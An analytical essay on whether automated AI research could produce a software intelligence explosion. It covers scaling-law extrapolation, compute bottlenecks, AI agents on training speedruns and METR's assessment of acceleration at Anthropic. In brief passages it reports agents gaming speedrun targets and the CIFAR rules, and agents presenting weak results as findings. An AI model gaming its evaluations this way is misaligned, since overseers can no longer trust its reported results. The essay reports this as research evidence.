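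To predict the loss of a large training run, researchers train several small models with different amounts of compute, tuning settings such as the learning rate for each size. They subtract *E*, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, from each model's loss and plot the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes. If the scaling law holds, the remainder is proportional to compute raised to the power −*b*, so the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −*b*. Researchers then extend the line to the larger run's compute and add *E* back to get the predicted loss.

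Suppose that *E* is 1.9 and that runs of 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 operations end with losses of 4.90, 4.28 and 3.79. Subtracting *E* leaves remainders of 3.00, 2.38 and 1.89. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the remainder by about 21%, so *b* is 0.1. Four more tenfold increases would bring the remainder down to 0.75, so a run of 10^22 operations should reach a loss of 2.65. If *b* were really 0.11 beyond the tested range, the loss would be 2.59. Under the fitted law, even that small improvement would take 2.5 times as much compute.

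Researchers choosing between two methods want to know which will be better at full size, and by how much. If both methods have the same *b*, their lines are parallel and the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every size, so a single small comparison is enough. If the slopes differ, the advantage grows or shrinks with size, and the lines may cross, in which case the method that is better in small runs is worse in large ones. Trial runs of several sizes can reveal a difference in slope if the lines stay straight, the researchers tune every run equally well, and the large run uses similar data. Loss also has to track the abilities the developer wants.

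In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues wrongly extrapolated from small models that developers should put most of their additional compute into larger models and little into more training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that models and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that the older rule becomes less efficient than the newer one at larger sizes. For a typical notable model of 2023, following the older rule would have taken 3.7 times as much compute. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the trial models, a failure to count some of their parameters and an unsuitable setting at the start of training. More careful researchers could have avoided the last two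 problems using the same chips, which gives some support to the idea that better thinking makes small runs more reliable.

### The argument from history

Growth rates collected by Cunningham and colleagues give an idea of how much rarer near-frontier experiments became during the decade of steady progress that Davidson's Forethought note cites. The compute in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of runs at, say, 1% of frontier size that the world's chips could support would fall by between a sixth and a third each year. After ten years there would be between a seventh and a sixtieth as many. (The chip figure may not hold for the whole decade.)

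If researchers needed near-frontier experiments as much as the less favourable of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies, a decline that large should have slowed progress. Small experiments may have been enough, or companies may have made up for the shortage by hiring more people, since staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year in the 2020s. Either explanation would support the critics' case, because in both a company manages with fewer large experiments.

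But the argument also assumes that "progress did not slow down" means researchers kept finding better methods. Measured algorithmic efficiency can keep rising without any new discoveries if earlier ones help more as training runs grow.

### Gains that grow with size

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found evidence that this happened. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach's team ran experiments to try to account for that reduction.

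Researchers took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and models that use only part of their network at a time bring the total to about 76, which is still some 290 times short of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain.

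The team therefore trained models of different sizes and fitted scaling laws to them. Undoing the main improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed the slope, so their benefit was about the same at every size. But the Transformer had a steeper slope than the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the lines to the scale of 2023 models gives an early Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. The better balance of model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the improvements that don't depend on size contribute 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two gains that grow with size account for 88% of its doublings. For a run of only 10^16 operations, the total gain would be about 20-fold.

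This weakens the historical argument considerably. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then kept buying chips would have measured a larger efficiency advantage over the LSTM each year, even if its researchers had discovered nothing else. A shortage of near-frontier experiments might therefore have led to fewer new methods without visibly slowing the measured efficiency gains.

Small experiments can still show which method is better. The Transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny runs, and runs of a few different sizes showed the gap widening with scale, so developers could have chosen correctly without a large test. However, Gundlach and colleagues warn that other valuable methods may look unimpressive in small runs or even do worse than existing ones. A company that screens all its ideas on small models would discard those methods and never learn of the mistake.

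The finding that progress favoured large runs seems less conclusive than Cunningham and colleagues suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues relied on the same kind of extrapolation that they warn about. Their largest model had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they extended lines that begin at 10^16 operations to runs about a million times larger. Small changes in the LSTM's slope would change the total gain, and few others have studied how LSTMs scale. The ranking of causes is more robust, since gains that grow with size still made up most of the total when the team raised or lowered the difference in slope by 25%. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the work on reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering.

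### If compute stopped growing

The prospects for a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on whether better algorithms need more compute to be useful. Forecasters usually assume that they don't, and model capability as algorithm quality *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 10 and *A* is 5, capability is 50. Doubling *A* to 10 doubles capability to 100, as the usual formula predicts. Raising *A* further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, whereas the usual formula gives 10,000. Capability then rises only with more compute, and doubling *T* to 20 raises it to 400. In this model, AI researchers on fixed chips could speed up progress until algorithms had caught up with compute, and then progress would stop.

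Nobody claims that AI development follows this formula exactly. Cunningham and colleagues also respond that laboratories may have found methods suited to large runs *because* they were scaling up. A company expecting ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for the best method at this year's size. It also cannot test methods that help only at sizes far beyond its budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

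A public contest offers a partial test of this reply. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can't use a bigger machine, so they have to improve the method. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports that contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Much of the early progress came from known techniques. Since January 2025 most contributions seem to have been original, and by April 2026 they had cut the time by a further 57%. That roughly doubles the speed each year without scaling up, much faster than the progress Gundlach and colleagues found at small sizes. The comparison is loose, because the contest measures time on particular chips rather than arithmetic operations, and its rules let contestants specialise in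 one narrow target. Still, the contest suggests that people can make rapid progress with fixed compute when they aim for it.

Some of those methods also work in much larger models. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe the case of Muon, an optimiser, which is the part of a training program that adjusts the model's parameters. Muon came out of the speedrun in October 2024 and cut the speedrun's training time by 21%. Developers have since used it for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's. A method found through small experiments evidently works at the frontier, but its use there doesn't show how much compute it saves at that size, or how many larger tests developers ran before they trusted it.

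### AI agents on small training problems

The speedrun also allows a direct comparison of people and AI agents. METR compared them by an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value than people only below that budget.

METR estimated that each 1% cut in training time had taken people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then had six AI models work from the March 2026 record, each spending up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut training time by about 1.5% and 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. People had put an estimated $250,000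 worth of labour into the speedrun by then.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. At $1,000 for each 1%, both fall below $200, and at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The speedrun's maintainer also judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's was worth merging into the shared code. Some of the rest came from tricks that exploited the exact target, such as stopping as soon as the loss reached it.

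Experiments accounted for around 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR attributes this to its own set-up, which gave each agent continuous access to 32 chips. The human contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents were running more experiments to make up for a lack of good ideas. For a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would need better ideas to make up for running fewer experiments.

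Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for agents' diminishing returns. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, with people able to reach all of them and an agent only those up to a certain height. The share of apples left is

λ × e^(−*h* − *g*) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*h*)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, and *h* and *g* are the amounts spent on human and agent work, each multiplied by how quickly that work finds apples. Suppose that λ is 0.3 and nobody has picked any apples yet. Enough agent work to make *g* equal to 2 finds 26% of the apples, the same amount again finds only another 3.5%, and no budget will ever find more than 30%. A better model that raises λ to 0.5 puts another 20% within reach, and then the gains dry up again.

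In this model, each new generation of agents produces a one-off jump, after which progress returns to the human pace. Progress could still sustain itself if each jump improved the next generation of agents by more than the previous jump did. Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, so the estimate is rough. They also leave out scarce compute and the possibility that human discoveries open up new work for agents. METR's results fit the general pattern, although the better agents did not plateau. Up to several thousand dollars, each doubling of their spending brought a roughly similar gain, so each further gain cost more.

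Newer models have made more progress. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power, has run agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours to improve on a human record of 2,990 steps by 2%. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the company published that August, compares 18 newer and older models that started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Its returns also diminished, from 280 steps saved on the first day to 284 over roughly the next seven and a half days. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally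 new method in any of the 153 runs.

The same experiment contains the best evidence that cleverer agents need fewer experiments. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs after equal numbers of experiments. Some agents also worked out how to learn more from each experiment. Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, mostly because of the random numbers used at the start. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that reusing those numbers removes most of the difference, which let it detect smaller improvements with the same compute. These results come from one small problem, though, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three runs after a day.

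Proxies that took less compute were less dependable. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, built a small numerical simulation of one step in the optimiser and found settings that made the step almost exact. In a training run, those settings did slightly worse than the standard ones, with a loss of 3.289 against 3.287. The agent had reached a plausible answer through thinking and simulation, but it needed the training run to find out that the answer was wrong.

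AI systems are getting similar results on other small problems. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable cut the record time for training a model to classify a standard set of small images from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had found no improvement. The researchers had to regrade Fable's work by hand because some of its other apparent gains came from gaming the rules.

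### Savings with a ceiling

Some ways of saving compute soon reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that runs a particular calculation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity, even perfect code can only double its speed. An AI system that raises this to 75% makes the kernel 1.5 times faster, and later improvements can add at most another factor of 1.33. By Amdahl's law, the whole training run speeds up by less than the kernel does. If the kernel takes 60% of the running time, doubling its speed makes training only 1.43 times faster.

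AI systems already make savings of this kind. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google described in 2025, made an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. If that kernel took up a tenth of the training time, the whole run would be just under 2% shorter. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. That is equivalent to adding a lot of chips without buying any, but if Google's stock of compute were growing 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, purchases would add as much in about two days. In January 2026 another system, TTT-Discover, beat the best human versions of a kernel used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold by more than 15%.

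Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as involving a 100,000-fold gain, which is nearly 17 doublings. If a kernel runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity, perfect code could at most double its speed, providing no more than one of those doublings. Most of the others would have to come from better training methods, which have no such obvious ceiling and have improved by orders of magnitude before. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to help less with new model designs than with work such as making finished models run faster, because testing a new design takes far more resources.

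## Research tasks that still need people

A leading speedrun contributor told METR that ideas had been the bottleneck. AI systems now write most of Anthropic's code and run well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people do, but people still choose most of the problems, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach has reached a dead end. Researchers call this judgement *research taste*. It takes years to acquire, so a company can't quickly get more. If AI systems can't supply it, a shortage of people who have it could hold back all the other work.

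### A cap set by the human tasks

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy institute, works out how strict such a limit would be in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The model divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, and on those its labour is interchangeable with people's. The others need people, and the staff concentrate on these as AI takes over the rest. The tasks are complements. With unlimited AI labour, research output would reach at most

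cap = 1 / *n*^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the staff could produce without AI. Here *n* is the share of tasks that still need people, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which makes the exponent 2.56.

When AI can do half the tasks, the cap is 2^2.56, or about 6. A factor of 2 comes from the staff spending all their time on half as many tasks. The remaining factor of 3 comes from abundant automated work partly making up for scarce human work. The cap rises to 35 when AI can do 75% of the tasks and to about 370 when it can do 90%.

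Automating more tasks therefore raises the cap on output steeply, but the company gets close to that cap only if it can run enough AI labour. The table applies the model's formula to limited amounts of AI labour and gives output as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the staff | AI labour worth 100 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
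|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 75% | 9 | 23 | 35 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 370 |

If AI supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff, raising the share of research tasks it can do from 75% to 90% increases output only from 9 to 11 times the level without AI, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. If AI supplies 100 times as much labour as the staff, the same increase in the share of tasks triples output.

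Nobody has measured σ for research tasks. The value of 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation, and Tadepalli allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. With half the tasks automated, the cap would be 2 if σ were 0, as in Amdahl's law, and 59 if σ were 0.83.

The share of tasks that AI can do is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) sorts the company's AI research and development into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it and rates how far AI has automated it. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). If AI could do only that much, the cap would be about 2.2. The share AI can do may be higher, since it might be capable of tasks that staff still lead.

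### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. AI's capability and efficiency would both have to improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Greater *capability* means AI can do a larger share of tasks, which raises the cap. Greater *efficiency* means each chip does more work on those tasks, which supplies the labour needed to approach the cap.

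Tadepalli uses *returns* to mean the number of times a quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in skilled human working time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more training compute. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human work. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45. One doubling of research effort would cut the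 human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raise the cap about 11-fold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a forecast, because the ranges reflect patchy historical data.

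On these figures, the supply of AI labour is a bigger obstacle than the tasks that need people. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while uncertainty about the elasticity accounts for 2%. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold. The lowest includes only the gains Gundlach and colleagues found that don't depend on the size of training runs. It gets only a sixth of the weight in the average because it measures the efficiency of training, while the model needs the efficiency of running finished systems. But gains that appear only as training runs grow may not be available in an explosion on fixed chips, so there is a case for giving the lowest estimate more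 weight.

The model leaves out experiment compute, but Tadepalli also considers a rough figure for the growth of research inputs that includes it, as the top of the plausible range. With that figure, efficiency returns fall to 0.8, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. A result so close to the threshold can't show that progress would get past a shortage of chips.

The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks behind it took people more than four hours, and those 15 determine how quickly the human share shrinks. If the calculation started from one-hour tasks, the returns would drop from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Most importantly, the model ranks tasks by length and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the AI's time horizon. A senior researcher may need only an hour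 to choose a project that occupies a team for months, and the model would count that decision as automated long ago.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to test its models' research judgement directly. Its researchers took sessions from January to March 2026 in which staff had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the person had taken a detour before getting back on track. They gave several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's next step or the person's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

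The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview performed at these two rates in everyday work, its suggestions would beat the researcher's moves more than half the time only if over two-thirds of those moves were bad choices.

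The improvement between models is more informative, because they were all tested on the same moments. It suggests that their judgement is improving along with their other abilities, at least as scored by a Claude judge. A model can also be useful without beating researchers on average, by offering a second opinion when they are about to go wrong. But somebody still needs the judgement to recognise which suggestion is better before knowing how the session ends.

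Choosing the next step is also a smaller decision than choosing the problem. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

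However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents could check each attempt against a score, so they could use trial and error where a researcher would have used judgement. This used some compute and saved a great deal of human work, but people still had to decide what was worth scoring.

Anthropic argues that a lack of research taste in AI systems may not matter much. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart. Even if Claude never acquired good taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small share of the work, and each of them would steer far more research than before. The company also thinks AI systems may eventually learn taste, as they learned to explain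 jokes.

The first argument depends on how far doing more research can make up for a shortage of people to direct it. If 5% of the work needs people, Tadepalli's model caps the increase in research output at over 2,000-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, but at only 20-fold with an elasticity of zero. The lower value seems more accurate for choosing problems, because running the wrong project quickly and well gains little. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas, tools and initiatives than they can pursue, and somebody has to choose among them. Still, even a 20-fold increase in research output would be enormous.

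### What eight times more code implies

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the increase in code implies for the output of Anthropic's researchers, who also have to think, plan experiments and talk to each other.

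Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other tasks. If they now produce eight times as much code, research output in the Cobb-Douglas case rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This result hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would spend only 17% of their time coding, so they would have to write code 23 times faster to produce that much, and research output would rise 2.7-fold. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding and need to be only about 5 times faster, and research output would rise 2.9-fold.

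The increase in code also counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. If coding and other work were perfect complements, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most have doubled their code, because they would have had no use for more. Kwa considers a 23-fold speed-up in coding implausibly high and concludes that the elasticity is above 0.5, which is consistent with Tadepalli's figure of 0.61.

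All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting by a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code and a 2.1-fold increase in research output. If half of the remaining code is also of little use, the gain in research output drops to about 1.5-fold. When code is easier to produce, people write things they would previously have skipped, so some discount of this kind is surely right. Kwa nevertheless considers a gain below 2 unlikely and puts the central estimate at about 2.5. Some colleagues at METR disagree, and one objected to concluding so much from a single measure.

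A developer who responded to the analysis said AI let their team test many more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before. The shortage of judgement may be different in research than in product work. Even in research, raising output per person does not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because experiments also need chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work about five times faster.

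### Optimising what can be measured

Several sceptics accept that AI has become very good at some research tasks but doubt that the rest will follow quickly. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's loss or raise its score on one test, but developers have to improve many things at once, and a model that scores higher on accuracy isn't always one that users find more helpful. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He expects these difficulties, and increasingly repetitive work as companies add more agents, to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

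Lambert trains language models himself, and he gave an example from that work in his earlier essay, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. While developing Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial data for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. They weren't looking for that effect, so an agent would have had no score to guide it there. He argued that research depends on looking through data, building intuition and sometimes betting on a large run because of a vague feeling.

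But narrow targets can produce broadly useful methods; the speedrun, for example, produced Muon. Developers can also give agents many tests at once, and an agent that runs thousands of experiments will come across lucky results, though it has to notice them. Lambert's point about repetition has better support so far, since agents in the speedruns had diminishing returns. His forecast of roughly linear progress needs more evidence, because it depends on friction growing about as fast as the models improve.

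*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that practice requires a reliable signal of success. For most work outside coding, that signal comes only from the real world, for example from customers, voters or soldiers at the front. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests while learning little about anything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

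Reed considers several ways around this. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Simulations don't help if their designer can't tell what success looks like, or if success depends on what millions of people want but haven't yet revealed. An AI could instead learn on the job after deployment, but its developers would first need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method works best. Reed also points out that tests mislead even in coding. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on bugs in real software.

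Reed's argument is strongest against the idea that automated AI research would soon produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. It gives much weaker reason to think that AI research itself will stall. AI companies use their own models to write a great deal of code, and Reed acknowledges that this gives them a real signal in that field. A company could therefore make AI software enormously more efficient, enough to meet Davidson's definition of an explosion, and end up with systems that excel at coding and AI research but not at running a business. Companies can also keep learning from customers while this happens, though only as fast as customers use the models and reveal what works.

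### Open-ended research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, who took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for chips. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

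Both agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors', but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Each gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of AI labour did not hold them back.

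The agents had regular feedback from AI reviewers, which never recommended accepting the papers and found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. AI systems could evidently recognise poor research, at least in part, before they could work out what to do instead. This is mildly encouraging for critics of the bottleneck argument, because a reliable AI reviewer could give agents the kind of signal they already use well on other tasks.

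Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Other AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one at a workshop in 2025, but conference reviews are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

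The study is good evidence that a gap existed in mid-2026, but it can't show that the gap is growing, because it did not follow models over time. It also did not test Claude Fable 5, which did far better than Opus 4.8 on the speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues plan to include Fable 5 in a larger round, where a clear improvement would be much stronger evidence of research taste than another speedrun record. Much of the evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

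## The measured speed-up at Anthropic in 2026

A METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, conducting the fullest test so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers well-specified tasks that benchmarks can grade.

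METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

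### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. Since October 2025, scores have risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15.

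The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are compatible with hardly any acceleration.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them distorts the comparison.

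The measured speed-up also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change of pace. An earlier analysis of that model, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggested that it might simply have been trained with more compute than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend.

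METR's evidence counts against this explanation. Its staff saw the compute figures and are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and the newer internal models make a single jump less plausible. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits the data quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, but the increase in pace would be about a third smaller than in METR's main estimate.

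METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled also rests on interviews and internal records. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

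METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it was due to AI. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

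### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list in general terms what was missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also lacks METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

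Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and that redaction matters most for the bottleneck argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. The finding is also about a company that keeps buying chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing, which is what the bottleneck argument is about.

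There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement. Its staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR had also criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

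### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI doubled the company's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold, because researchers are only one of the inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates the *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

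The calculation treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which researchers raise by discovering "compute multipliers". It assumes that training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so the multipliers had to supply all the extra progress. If multipliers normally supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate, or two and a half times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

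Researchers also need experiment compute to find these improvements. Cotra models this with a Cobb-Douglas function that weights labour and experiment compute equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Cotra also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than usual. Under these assumptions, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

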